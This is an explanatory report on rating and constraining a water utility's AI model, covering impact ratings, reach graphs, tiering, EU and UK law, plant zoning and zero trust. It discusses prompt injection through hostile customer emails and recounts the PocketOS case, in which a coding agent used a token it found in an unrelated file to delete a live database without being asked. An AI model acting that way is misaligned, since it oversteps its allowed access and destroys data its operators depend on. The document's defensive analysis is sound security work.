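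The third difficulty is that staff rely on output that may be wrong. Business impact analysis mostly measures the harm from a system being down, but an assistant can do more harm while it's running. Staff read the email themselves if the assistant fails completely, but they may not look for two days if it summarises forty complaints about brown water as "routine enquiries". The agencies add that even an agent with access to good records may answer from what the model learned in training, often without making this clear. This matters a great deal in roles that need consistent accuracy.

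Wrong output is a loss of integrity in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't fit NIST's definition well, because nobody has changed or destroyed information without authorisation. A rater who follows that definition closely could leave out hallucination. It would be better to treat the assistant's answers as a type of information and rate them by how staff use them. If the assistant's summary of complaints were the company's only early warning of contamination, the integrity rating would be high, and so would the overall level.

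### Rating single actions

A single rating doesn't suit an assistant that can both summarise an email and order a street's water turned off. In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and choosing safeguards to match, whereas MATRA's impact matrix rates assets. The guidance gives no scale or formula, so the ratings below are only one way the water company might apply it. Likelihood here means the chance that the assistant takes the action wrongly, through a mistake or an attack.

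| Action | Impact | Likelihood | Can the company reverse it? | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the copied sensor records | Low | Moderate | Nothing to reverse | Read-only login |
| File a routine repair order | Low | Moderate | Yes, until a crew sets out | Daily limit on orders |
| Close a complaint as a duplicate | Moderate | Moderate | Yes, if someone notices | Weekly check of a sample |
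| Order a street's supply turned off | High | Low | Not for the people who had no water | An engineer approves |
| Delete its own log | High | Low | No | The company blocks it |

Reversibility can make a fallible model acceptable. The company can tolerate a wrong repair order if someone cancels it ten minutes later. But reversibility often has a time limit, and the second row depends on someone reading the order before the crew leaves. Delaying all non-urgent orders by half an hour would help ensure that someone does.

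The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions, such as system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records, before the agent takes them. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. A confirmation policy that the model applies itself, like OpenAI's, follows this advice only in part. Rating each action also saves effort. If the assistant files 300 routine orders a week and five orders to turn off a supply, an engineer who only has to approve the second kind reads five orders instead of 305, and is more likely to read them properly.

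As with STRIDE, rating items one at a time can miss their combined effect. Wrongly closing one complaint as a duplicate is a small, reversible mistake, but closing forty from the same district could hide a contaminated water main, even though each closure would have the same rating. Ordinary code could count closures by district and alert someone after the fifth, but only if a designer had anticipated such a series.

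### Too many high ratings

Critics of the high water mark object that it rates too much as high. Suppose that each of the three properties independently has a 20% chance of a high rating. The share of systems that end up high is

$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$$

Systems that hold many types of information are more likely to be rated high, because a high rating for any one type makes the whole system high. This particularly affects general-purpose assistants, which may handle nearly every type of information the organisation has. When half the systems are rated high, the rating no longer helps anyone decide where to spend money.

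NIST defends the rule by arguing that, in most cases, a compromise of one of the three properties ultimately affects the others. A thief who reads an administrator's password, for example, can then alter records or shut the system down. This is a good reason to protect a system's passwords to the standard of its most sensitive function, but a weaker reason to buy a standby site for a system rated high only because its contents are secret.

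Agencies can tailor a control baseline, but they need a specific exception for every control they leave out. NIST also ties some controls to a single property, so a system with a low availability rating doesn't need a standby site, no matter how secret its contents are. For pumps and similar equipment, NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* provides baselines already tailored to each of the three levels. NIST released a draft of the guide's next revision in September 2026. Business impact analysis also helps, because one system rated high can have a recovery time of two hours and another two days.

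### Owners who misjudge their own systems

The other main criticism is that owners are poor judges of their own systems. A high rating costs them money and delays their projects, while much of the harm from a failure may fall on other people. They may also not know how others use a system. The manager who rated the water company's assistant as low assumed that staff check its drafts, but they may have stopped doing so within a month.

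NIST requires agencies to categorise systems as an organisation-wide exercise that involves senior officials, so the team that runs a system can't settle its rating alone. Its contingency planning guide recommends consulting the organisations that send data to the system or receive data from it. NIST also publishes a guide that maps common types of information to security categories, which gives raters a reference point beyond their own opinion. These measures should catch careless ratings, but they do less about budget pressure to misrate a system, which senior officials also face.

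Consequence-driven engineering goes further by having the team consider what damage an adversary would want to do, as well as what the owner thinks it could withstand (Freeman et al.). When team members give an event very different scores, they discuss the reasons and record them in writing, so a later reader can see who assumed what. The organisation's leaders then confirm the final list.

The owner still largely sets the threshold, on the grounds that nobody knows better how much damage the organisation can take. That is probably true, but the organisation's customers may be able to take less. A two-day loss of supply might bring the water company only some bad publicity, but it might kill a customer who needs water for dialysis at home.

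## Rating systems by what they can reach, and designation by law

The water company rated its assistant low because of what it stores and how staff use it. The rating could be different if the rater instead looked at everything that depends on the assistant or that someone could change through it, or left the decision to the law.

Rating a system by what it can reach does not require predicting what its language model will do. The rater examines the system's permissions and connections, which are facts about its configuration, and can repeat the rating whenever someone connects a new tool.

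### Tracing what depends on a system

Paulsen, Boyens and colleagues (2018), in *Criticality Analysis Process Model*, adapted a method from safety engineering for NIST. It has five processes:

1. The organisation decides on its procedure for the analysis.
2. A programme manager identifies the activities that are vital to the organisation's goals.
3. A system designer works out which systems those activities use, and how critical each one is.
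4. Engineers do the same for the components of each critical system.
5. The team works back up from the components, tracing their connections, and adjusts the ratings.

Raters consider what happens when a part is down, impaired, working normally or working harder than usual. They also consider "unintended operations", in which the part does its job but produces extra outputs or actions. A hijacked assistant fits this description well, since it may still answer the customer's email while filing an unwanted work order.

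A component generally gets no higher a rating than the most critical system it supports. A narrow reading of this rule would cap the water company's assistant at moderate, because the assistant supports ticketing and the pumps run without it. Paulsen and colleagues tell the team to look for any other connection that could affect the organisation's goals, so a careful team might still find a path to the pumps. But the analysis is organised around what a system contributes to rather than what it can change, which is what matters to an attacker.

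US federal agencies combine several criteria. Mulvaney (2018), in *Strengthening the Cybersecurity of Federal Agencies*, a memorandum from the White House budget office, allows an agency to designate information or a system as a high value asset on any of three grounds:

- **Informational value:** the government, or an adversary, would prize the information.
- **Mission essential:** without the asset, the agency can't perform its primary essential functions in the expected time.
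- **Federal civilian enterprise essential:** the asset serves a critical function in keeping the civilian government as a whole secure and resilient.

The third ground comes closest to rating a system by what it can reach. A service that logs staff in to other systems may hold little information of its own, but an attacker who controls it can get into all those systems. The budget office and the Department of Homeland Security can also designate assets at an agency because of their potential impact on national security, so the owner doesn't always decide which assets are designated. If an assessment finds a flaw that the agency decides not to fix, the head of the agency has to sign a letter accepting the risk.

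### Whatever controls a critical system is critical

Microsoft's administrative tiers go further than NIST's model by counting control as well as support. Many organisations manage their accounts with Active Directory, a Microsoft product that determines who can log in to what. Loder (2017), in *Securing Privileged Access for the AD Admin*, puts it in tier 0, servers in tier 1 and workstations in tier 2. Tier 0 contains:

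- the domain controllers, which are the servers that run Active Directory
- the credentials of its administrators
- any system where someone uses those credentials
- anything or anyone with administrative control over any of these.

The last rule greatly extends tier 0. If a domain controller runs on a virtual machine, the people who manage the virtual machines and their storage are tier 0 administrators. An antivirus product belongs to tier 0 if its console can send instructions to a domain controller.

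Knudsen, Shamir and Kohler (2023) explain in *What is Tier Zero* that control is transitive, so if A controls B and B controls C, then A controls C. The "clean source principle" requires everything that a system's security depends on to be as trustworthy as the system itself. This includes things that wouldn't be enough for an attack on their own, such as a password when the login also requires a physical security key.

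Microsoft has since replaced the tiers with "planes" that also cover cloud services. *Enterprise access model* advises organisations to prevent lower planes from controlling higher ones, whether through attacks or through "abuse of legitimate processes". The second route matters most for an assistant, because filing a work order is a legitimate process. *Design an enterprise access architecture* now lists AI agents, along with people and applications, among the ways into a firm's systems.

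### The water company's assistant as a graph

Suppose that, years ago, engineers set up the water company's ticketing system so that some work orders automatically start a job on a maintenance server. That server can install new settings on the pump controllers. Nobody thought of this when the company connected its assistant to ticketing. If an arrow means "can change", the graph is:

$$\text{assistant} \to \text{ticketing} \to \text{maintenance server} \to \text{pump control}$$

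Let $I(u)$ be the rating of system $u$ by the harm its own failure would cause. A system's rating by reach is the highest such rating among the systems that can be reached from it by following the arrows, including itself:

$$R(v) = \max_{u \,\in\, \text{reach}(v)} I(u)$$

The company could remove either the assistant's permission to write to ticketing or ticketing's permission to start jobs on the maintenance server.

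| System | Rated alone | Rated by reach | Assistant can't write to ticketing | Ticketing can't start jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump control | High | High | High | High |
| Maintenance server | Moderate | High | High | High |
| Ticketing | Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| Assistant | Low | **High** | **Low** | Moderate |

If the company removes the assistant's write access to ticketing, the assistant's rating falls back to low, but staff have to file the orders it drafts. If the company instead stops ticketing from starting jobs, the assistant can still file orders, and an engineer starts the jobs by hand. I expect the second change to be better for most companies, because it also stops a thief with a repair clerk's password from reaching the pumps.

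The graph starts outside the company, with an arrow from every customer to the assistant, because customers can email the assistant and a hostile email may hijack it. Under the clean source principle, each customer would have to be as trustworthy as the pump control system. That is impossible, so the company has to remove an arrow somewhere.

### When everything turns out to be critical

Inherited ratings spread quickly. Loder warns that some organisations may find all their systems in tier 0, in which case the tiers no longer help them decide what to protect.

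A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose that a company has 1,000 systems, each of which can change $c$ others on average, with the links placed at random. If $c$ is greater than 1, a given critical system can most likely be reached from a large share $s$ of the others, where

$$s = 1 - e^{-cs}$$

With $c = 2$, the share is about 80%, or 800 systems. With $c = 0.5$, there is no such large group, and on average only about one other system can reach the critical one. Real networks aren't random, but the model suggests that removing links can shrink the critical group far more than proportionally. Loder similarly wants administrators to keep tier 0 small, and would rather have five credentials in it than 100.

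It also helps to be selective about drawing arrows. If a work order can only start a job that restarts a sensor logger, ticketing has no meaningful control over the maintenance server. In their review of Active Directory's built-in groups, Knudsen and colleagues leave out a group whose members can create policies but can't apply them to anything, because they know of no way to use it to compromise tier 0. But they include two other groups because these have special rights on the domain controllers, even though neither has a known attack path.

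Reach doesn't measure likelihood, either. If each of the three steps from the assistant to the pumps independently had a one in ten chance of working, an attack would succeed on average once in a thousand attempts, but the assistant would still be rated high. That rating is reasonable for deciding how carefully to examine a system, but not for estimating how often it will cause harm.

### Credentials within reach

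A graph of granted permissions can miss paths, because an agent may find credentials that nobody meant to give it. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database this way on 24 April 2026 (the date is from the AI Incident Database). Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is the founder's first-hand account, written before the data was recovered. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* is a first-hand account from Railway, which hosted the database. The two accounts agree on the main events.

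1. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's test environment when it ran into a problem with some login details.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It found a Railway access token in a file on the user's machine. Crane says that the file had nothing to do with the task and that he had created the token to add and remove web domains.
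4. It used the token to send Railway one deletion request. Railway's software carried out the request at once, and the volume held the live database.

Crane restored a three-month-old backup, and rental firms spent the Saturday working out who had booked which car. Railway later recovered the data, and Crane confirmed this, according to the Financial Express article *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*.

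Crane says that Railway didn't offer tokens with limited access. Abdelwahab says that it did, and that the token in this case had the widest access available, but concedes that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. Either way, the token could delete the live database, and Crane says he didn't know that.

Crane also quotes a "confession" in which the agent lists the safety rules it broke. This is weak evidence of why it acted, because the model wrote it afterwards, when Crane asked for an explanation. The deletion request is much better evidence of what the agent could reach.

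The agent's task was that of a low-risk helper in a test environment, but the credentials it could reach made it as critical as the live database. Loder's rules treat any system where someone uses a tier 0 credential as tier 0, and a machine that stores a usable token should be treated the same way. Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges* recommends limiting how many machines expose administrative credentials, and keeping administrative work off machines used for email and web browsing. A coding agent that reads web pages on a developer's laptop can easily violate both recommendations.

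To include credentials, a rater can build the graph in rounds:

1. List everything the agent can change with the permissions it has been given.
2. List everything it can read, and search that for passwords, keys and tokens.
3. Add whatever each credential opens, according to the service that issued it.
4. Repeat until a round adds nothing new.

Suppose the water company stops its assistant from writing to the ticketing system but leaves the maintenance server's password in a settings file. If the assistant can run commands and read that file, its rating goes back up to high. If its only tools are an email reader and a search function that can't open the file, the password doesn't add to what the assistant can reach, though it still helps anyone who breaks into the machine.

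Railway has since changed its software so that deletions requested this way take effect only after 48 hours and can be undone until then. This makes a mistaken deletion much less harmful, though it doesn't reduce what the agent can reach.

### Keeping an inventory of what agents can do

A firm with dozens of agents needs a written record of what each can reach. Software makers already publish bills of materials, which list the components in a product. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose a similar record for agents, in a format that software can read. It covers:

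- the agent's owner, purpose and model
- its tools, with their permissions and side effects
- the scope of its credentials
- its memory and data sources, and how sensitive the data is
- how much it can do without a person, and which actions need approval
- which other agents it can delegate to
- what it logs, and whether someone could alter the logs.

Dutta and Moharir filled in the record for 13 open-source agents. Seven combined high autonomy with powerful tools, which the researchers treat as a reason to review an agent first, not as a finding that it is unsafe. The logs were generally poor. On a 0-to-100 scale of how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident, coding agents averaged 34.6 and document-retrieval agents averaged 21.0.

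The record is most useful for detecting changes. A firm can compare two versions before each release and halt it if someone has added a tool or removed an approval step. In a test, the researchers' software identified all 33 such changes. Comparing two structured files should catch them, so the test is weak evidence that the files would be accurate in practice.

Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the record depends on accurate declarations. PocketOS would probably have listed "custom domains" as the scope of its token, because that is what Crane believed. A firm therefore needs to check each declared credential with the service that issued it, and search for undeclared ones.

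### Designation by law

Owners can underrate their own systems, so a law may require protection even if the owner thinks it is not worth the money. The law can also cover risks that no single owner would see, such as hundreds of banks relying on the same supplier.

The main European rules apply to different things.

| Rules | What they apply to | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 directive (EU) | Organisations in listed sectors | Mostly automatic, by sector and size |
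| Critical Entities Resilience directive (EU) | Organisations that provide essential services | National governments |
| AI Act (EU) | Intended uses of AI systems | The system's provider, at first |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA (EU) | Functions of financial firms, and their technology suppliers | The firm for functions; EU supervisors for suppliers |
| Critical third parties regime (UK) | Suppliers to financial firms | The Treasury |

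The EU's NIS2 directive applies to organisations. If the water company were in the EU and had 300 staff, it would be an "essential entity". It would have to manage the security risks to all the systems it uses for its operations or services, including risks from suppliers. It would also have to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. The assistant would be covered only because the company is, and NIS2 doesn't determine whether the assistant is more critical than the billing system.

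The Critical Entities Resilience directive deals with hazards such as floods, sabotage and terrorism, and leaves cybersecurity to NIS2. It gave governments until 17 July 2026 to identify the critical entities in 11 sectors. Any organisation they identify is also an essential entity under NIS2, whatever its size.

Size thresholds are easy to apply but can be arbitrary. The UK's 2018 network and information systems regulations apply to suppliers of drinking water to 200,000 people or more. The invented company is just large enough to be covered. If it supplied 199,000 people, it would not be, though a hijacked assistant would be just as dangerous.

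The AI Act's high-risk category includes AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, and in critical digital infrastructure. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure or people's health and safety, but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. It includes systems that monitor water pressure and excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

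An assistant that sorts email and drafts work orders is probably not a safety component. It might become one if the company came to rely on it to detect falling pressure or contaminated water. Changing the assistant's purpose in this way could also give the company the legal duties of a provider, which are much heavier than those of a user. This could happen gradually as engineers change how they use the assistant, without anyone at the company having considered the legal consequences.

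The high-risk duties in this category were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and national governments backed 2 December 2027 as the new date. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, which made it harder for firms to classify borderline cases early.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires a bank to identify its critical or important functions, meaning those whose disruption would materially harm its finances, services or compliance with its licence conditions. If an assistant supports such a function, the bank needs stricter contract terms with the supplier and an exit plan. The same assistant could be subject to these requirements in the payments department but not in the staff canteen.

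EU supervisors also designate critical technology suppliers to the financial sector and then oversee them directly. They base designation on factors such as how many important firms rely on a supplier and how hard it would be to replace. The UK Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it.

The EU's first list, from November 2025, had 19 suppliers. It included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which all sell access to language models, but no company whose main business is developing them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. The supervisors must update the list every year. The UK had not designated any suppliers by January 2026, when the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Treasury to designate critical AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

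### Three answers for one assistant

| Basis | Rating of the water company's assistant | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Low | Staff stop checking its work |
| Reach | High | The company removes a write permission |
| Law | Covered as part of an essential entity, but probably not high-risk AI | The company uses it to protect people's safety |

When rating by harm, the raters missed the path to the pumps because they considered the assistant on its own. They could have found it by asking what an attacker could do with the assistant's permissions, but the method doesn't require them to trace those permissions through two other systems.

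Rating a system by reach misses harm done through people who rely on its output. After the company removes the write permission, the assistant is rated low, even if staff rely on its summaries to learn that the water has turned brown. A false summary can delay a warning without changing anything on another computer. The company could add people to the graph, with an arrow from the assistant to anyone who acts on its output without checking. If it doesn't, it should use the higher of the harm and reach ratings.

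The legal categories leave out most of the differences between deployments. The AI Act classifies an assistant by its intended use, so an accidental path through the ticketing system to the pumps probably wouldn't make the assistant high-risk. NIS2 requires the company to manage that risk, but someone at the company has to find the path first. A company that meets its legal duties therefore still needs its own rating.

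The company that supplies the model also belongs in the graph. It can change the assistant's behaviour with an update, so it inherits the assistant's high rating under the transitive rule. EU supervisors and the UK Treasury can designate such a supplier if enough of the financial sector depends on it. In the water sector, NIS2 mostly leaves the water company to manage the supplier's security, and a small utility has little influence over a large AI company. A bill that the UK government introduced in November 2025 would let regulators designate critical suppliers in sectors such as water and energy too. Until a regulator designates the supplier, the utility's main protection is to limit what the assistant can change.

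## Network zones and zero trust applied to language models

Operators of pumps, turbines and production lines were limiting what office software could change long before anyone connected a language model to it. They put the plant on its own network and control what enters it. Much operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical processes, can't check who sent a command, so the network has to do so. Under zero trust, by contrast, coming from the right network is no reason to trust a request. A firm with both a plant and a language model assistant will probably need to combine the two approaches.

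### From the valve to the office

Engineers usually map an industrial site with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels, from sensors and valves at level 0 to the corporate network at level 5. The table follows CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries, led by those of the US and Australia, published in December 2025. The third column adds the invented water company's systems.

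| Level | What it contains | At the water company | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Email, billing, ticketing, the assistant | Language models and agents for office work; analysis of exported plant data |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Maintenance server, database of past sensor readings | Predicting when equipment will need maintenance |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Control room screens | Detecting early signs of a fault |
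| 1 | Local controllers | The small computers that run each pump | Lightweight models that detect unusual readings |
| 0 | Field devices | Sensors, valves, pump motors | None; these devices supply the data |

Operators usually put a buffer network, also called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), between levels 3 and 4. No connection runs straight through it. For example, a plant server sends sensor readings to a server in the buffer, and office software collects them there. An attacker who takes over an office computer can reach the buffer but needs a second way in to reach the plant. Engineers who work remotely log in to a jump host, a closely guarded computer in the buffer and the only entry point for remote access.

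Where data only needs to leave the plant, an operator can install a one-way gateway, or data diode. Typically, the plant side has a light transmitter and the office side has only a receiver, so a mistyped firewall rule can't reverse the flow and a hijacked assistant in the office can't send anything back through the gateway. But the office also can't confirm to the plant that the readings arrived. The diode protects the pumps from attacks from the office, but thieves can still steal the readings once they reach the office.

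Operators record which flows they allow in a communication matrix. Klarer and Schlehuber (2022), in *Zoning and Conduits for Railways*, a guide for the EU's cybersecurity agency, give each pair of network classes one of three entries: both directions, read-only, or prohibited. In general, they allow direct communication only between classes of equal or neighbouring criticality. If a company has $n$ classes in order of criticality, the number of directed flows between different classes falls from

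$$n(n-1) \quad \text{to} \quad 2(n-1)$$

With five classes, the number falls from 20 to 8. With ten, it falls from 90 to 18, but data from the plant may then have to pass through several intermediate networks to reach the office. Klarer and Schlehuber warn that too few classes weaken security, while too many complicate the rules and obstruct systems that merge data from different sources, including AI.

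### Dividing a plant into zones

IEC 62443 is the main international series of standards for securing industrial control systems, and part 3-2 covers zoning. Part 3-2 calls the connections between zones conduits and defines a conduit as a group of communication channels with common security requirements (ISA, 2020, the US edition). Its zoning procedure has five main steps, which the water company would apply to its pumps as follows.

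1. **Define the system.** The company lists the equipment that controls the pumps, draws a perimeter around it and marks every point of access. This should reveal the forgotten link that lets some work orders start jobs on the maintenance server.
2. **Assess the initial risk.** It works out the worst that could happen if someone compromised the system, before taking any credit for safeguards. Here the worst case is unsafe water.
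3. **Divide the system into zones and conduits.** Plant equipment goes in different zones from office equipment. Safety equipment, wireless devices, temporarily connected laptops and anything that connects from outside also get separate zones.
4. **Assess each zone and conduit in detail.** If the initial risk is more than the company will tolerate, it examines threats, vulnerabilities, consequences and likelihood for each one.
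5. **Set a target security level.** The company chooses how capable an attacker each zone and conduit must withstand. It then compares the risk that remains under its existing safeguards with what it can tolerate, and adds safeguards where needed. Senior managers approve the result.

ISA/IEC 62443 doesn't prescribe a method for scoring risk, as the security firm Dragos explains in *Understanding ISA/IEC 62443*, so two companies could follow the same steps and set different security targets for the same pump.

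Under the rule for safety equipment, if a company puts something unrelated to safety in a safety zone, the whole zone still counts as safety-related. A language model assistant on the same network as an emergency chlorine shut-off would therefore have to meet the shut-off's requirements, and it would be much easier to move the assistant off that network.

Few companies get to zone a plant before they build it. For an existing plant, Klarer and Schlehuber recommend starting with a single buffer between office devices and plant devices, and blocking direct traffic between the two groups. Finer divisions can wait for maintenance periods. They also point out that backups can defeat good zoning if every zone sends them to one shared place. Cline's shared file cache caused a similar problem by connecting two jobs that were supposed to be separate.

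If nobody will take responsibility for a system found during the inventory, they suggest considering whether to shut it down, which may well prompt someone to claim it.

### Four levels of attacker

The target levels run from 1 to 4. The definitions below come from *Security Lifecycles*, a paper by ISAGCA, the standard's industry alliance. The descriptions of typical attackers come from OT Security Notes' *IEC 62443 SL Mapping* (2026).

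| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental | – | – | – | Someone who makes a mistake |
| 2 | Simple | Low | General | Low | An amateur hacker or a disgruntled employee |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate | Activist hackers or organised crime |
| 4 | Sophisticated | Extensive | Specific to control systems | High | A government |

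The last column is only a guide, because a disgruntled engineer who has run the pumps for ten years has the skills of a level 3 attacker.

A company also has to distinguish the level it wants (the target) from the level a product can provide (its capability) and the level the installed system reaches (the achieved level). The target can be a list of numbers, one for each of the standard's seven basic requirements. A zone then meets its target if, for every requirement $k$,

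$$SL^{\text{achieved}}_k \ge SL^{\text{target}}_k$$

The pump zone might need level 3 for restricting data flows but only level 1 for confidentiality, since the readings aren't very secret. Setting a separate level for each requirement avoids the high water mark problem, where one high rating raises the level for all of them.

Language models fit these levels poorly, because the levels are based on the assumption that attackers use their own skills. An outsider who knows nothing about pumps can send a hostile email to an assistant, and if the assistant can search the engineering manuals and send commands to the plant, it can work out which valve to close. The company should therefore set the target level for any conduit from the assistant to the plant according to what the assistant could do with its access, rather than how skilled the company's customers are.

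### What nine agencies advise on AI in plants

The December 2025 guidance reports that operators typically use predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant. This describes common practice, and the guidance is voluntary, but its recommendations would be hard to follow with a language model inside the plant network.

The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system, or passes it through an intermediary, so the AI system has no persistent access to the plant. Data bound for the business network should travel one way and stop at a staging server that keeps an audit trail. Any new connection, such as remote access for a supplier, needs approval and should go through the existing buffer network or jump host.

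Exporting the data also creates a risk. CISA and its partners warn that an attacker can use centralised plant data to plan a more precise attack, and that network diagrams and safety documents stay valuable for years. The water company could export pump readings but keep the wiring diagrams in the plant. A thief would then get less information from the assistant, but the assistant would also be less useful to an engineer working on a fault.

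Suppliers can undermine this arrangement without anyone at the plant deciding to change it. Some plant devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. The agencies advise buyers to ask whether the device can run without constant access to the supplier's cloud, and to insist on being able to switch off the AI features.

The plant also has to keep working if the AI fails. The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and operators to set performance thresholds for switching back. If a model that predicts pump failures starts missing them, the water company can return to servicing pumps on a fixed schedule. Manual control only works as a fallback if staff still know how to do it, so the agencies also warn about the loss of skills.

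The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and it can hallucinate. Safety here means physical safety, such as preventing a chlorine overdose. The wording falls slightly short of a ban and doesn't rule out AI that advises a person. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies accept systems that recommend actions to operators but advise limiting active control by AI unless a person is involved.

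It is less clear what counts as a safety decision. Nobody would ask the water company's assistant to set the chlorine dose, but sorting complaints about the taste of the water is arguably one too, even though the assistant is at level 4 and has no connection to the plant.

### Checking every request

Network zones do little to restrict what happens within a zone. If the assistant and the billing system share an office network, zoning alone doesn't stop one from querying the other. Zero trust was a response to this gap. According to NKCS's *BSI Zero Trust position paper published*, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) derives zero trust from the assumption that an attacker has already got in, and bases it on minimal rights for every user, device and program.

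A zero trust design usually has a policy decision point, which decides whether to allow a request, and an enforcement point, which carries out the decision. Suppose the water company's assistant tries to close a complaint as a duplicate.

1. The assistant's request goes to a gateway in front of the ticketing system. The gateway is the enforcement point.
2. The gateway checks a short-lived token that proves which program is calling and which member of staff, if any, it is working for.
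3. The decision point compares the request with the policy. It can consider the action, the record, the time and how many complaints the assistant has closed that day.
4. If the policy allows the request, the gateway passes on that one request and logs it. The next request goes through the same check.

Both points have to be ordinary software outside the model, so that hijacking the model doesn't change its permissions.

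The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners apply zero trust to agents, which they advise firms to use only for low-risk tasks for now. Their May 2026 guidance calls for continuous authentication and "centralized policy decision points for each action" (quoted in Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*). A login at the start of the day is not enough, because a single hostile email can redirect an agent between one action and the next.

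### The French and German principles

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published *Security Recommendations for a Generative AI System*, its architecture advice for language models, in April 2024. The main uses it had in mind were summaries, document search, chatbots and writing code. Much of the advice is about isolation. ANSSI recommends separate environments for training, deployment and everyday use. It also recommends that a system on the internet sit behind a gateway with filters on both sides, and that it not check logins against the organisation's internal directory.

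ANSSI's 2024 advice also included parts of a zero trust design. It recommended documenting, filtering, encrypting and authenticating every flow between the AI system and other software, and separately checking what each caller may do. It advised against letting an AI system automatically carry out critical actions, such as bank transactions, changes to the network or anything with a physical effect on people. It also recommended having a way to keep the service running without AI.

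In August 2025 ANSSI and the BSI published a joint paper organised around zero trust. Universidad de los Andes' *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, a catalogue of AI policies, lists the paper's six principles and notes that the paper prescribes no particular technology. The second column below therefore shows only one way for the water company to apply the principles.

| Principle | Possible measure at the water company |
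|---|---|
| Authentication and authorisation | The gateway checks the assistant's identity and rights on every call |
| Input and output restrictions | The software removes images and outside links from the assistant's answers |
| Sandboxing | The assistant opens customers' attachments in an isolated environment with no network access |
| Monitoring, reporting and controlling | An alert goes to staff after the fifth closed complaint from one district, and they can switch the assistant off |
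| Threat intelligence | The security team tests new kinds of prompt injection against the assistant |
| Awareness | Staff learn that a summary can be wrong or slanted |

The first three measures limit what a hijacked assistant can do, and the last three mostly help people notice that something has gone wrong. The agencies treat the model's output like any unverified request. Kühn (2025), a BSI official, summarises the paper in *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben* as saying that blind trust in the output is dangerous and fully autonomous operation without human oversight is inadvisable. ANSSI, the French agency, also says people should supervise critical decisions in its own summary, *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026).

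The agencies don't claim that following all six principles makes a system safe. Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025), which names the wrong French agency as co-author of the guidance, reports that a firm that does so may still have "residual risks". A policy point can reject a request that the assistant isn't authorised to make, but it is less able to stop an authorised request that the assistant makes because of a stranger's email.

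### Adding zero trust to plant zones

US agencies combined zero trust with zones in CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (April 2026). Its rules apply to any software that tries to connect to a plant, although the guide isn't about language models. It warns that applying office-style zero trust across a whole plant is "neither reasonable nor feasible". It treats the separation plants already have as the baseline and aligns its advice with IEC 62443.

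The guide also advises operators to keep enforcing and testing the separation between network zones, because air-gapped networks end up connected to others and firewall rules become too permissive. Operators can also divide zones more finely, for example by separating control equipment from safety equipment. On controllers that support it, they can set read and write permissions for individual data points, so that a program can read the chlorine level but not change the dose.

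CISA and its partners are especially firm that the office and the plant should not share an identity management system. Attackers who stole office credentials have used shared logins to move into plant networks. If the water company's office directory also controlled access to the pumps, anyone who took it over could reach the pumps, however good the buffer network was.

Each zone should also be able to keep running if its outside connections fail. A zero trust design that required a server in the office to approve every pump command would break this rule.

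### Where the water company's assistant goes

The assistant belongs in its own zone at level 4. Its security needs differ from those of the billing system and the staff's computers because it constantly reads text from strangers and they mostly don't. The company also removes the ticketing system's ability to start jobs on the maintenance server. The assistant and the plant data it uses then have the following conduits.

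| Flow | Direction | Identity | Limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer email | Mail server to assistant | The mail server's account; the sender counts as a stranger | No access to other customers' records while handling the email |
| Text for the model | Assistant to the model's supplier, answer back | The company's key for that service | Only the supplier's address, and only with that key |
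| Ticket search | Assistant to ticketing, results back | The assistant's, plus that of the person it is working for | Only tickets which that person may read |
| Sensor readings | Plant to buffer to office copy | The plant database's account | Data diode |
| Sensor search | Assistant to office copy, results back | The assistant's, plus that of the person it is working for | Read-only |
| Routine work order | Assistant to ticketing | The assistant's, plus a record of the email or person behind the order | Daily limit; no order can start a job |
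| New pump settings | Engineer to plant, through the jump host | The engineer's separate plant account, with a second login factor | The assistant has no route |

Only the sensor readings travel one way. A search needs a two-way conduit, even with a read-only login, because the results have to come back. Ticket search results can therefore bring in a customer's hostile instruction.

The supplier's key needs its own rule because an attacker may have an account with the same supplier, as in the attack on Claude Cowork. A gateway that adds the company's key itself and rejects requests carrying any other key would block that route.

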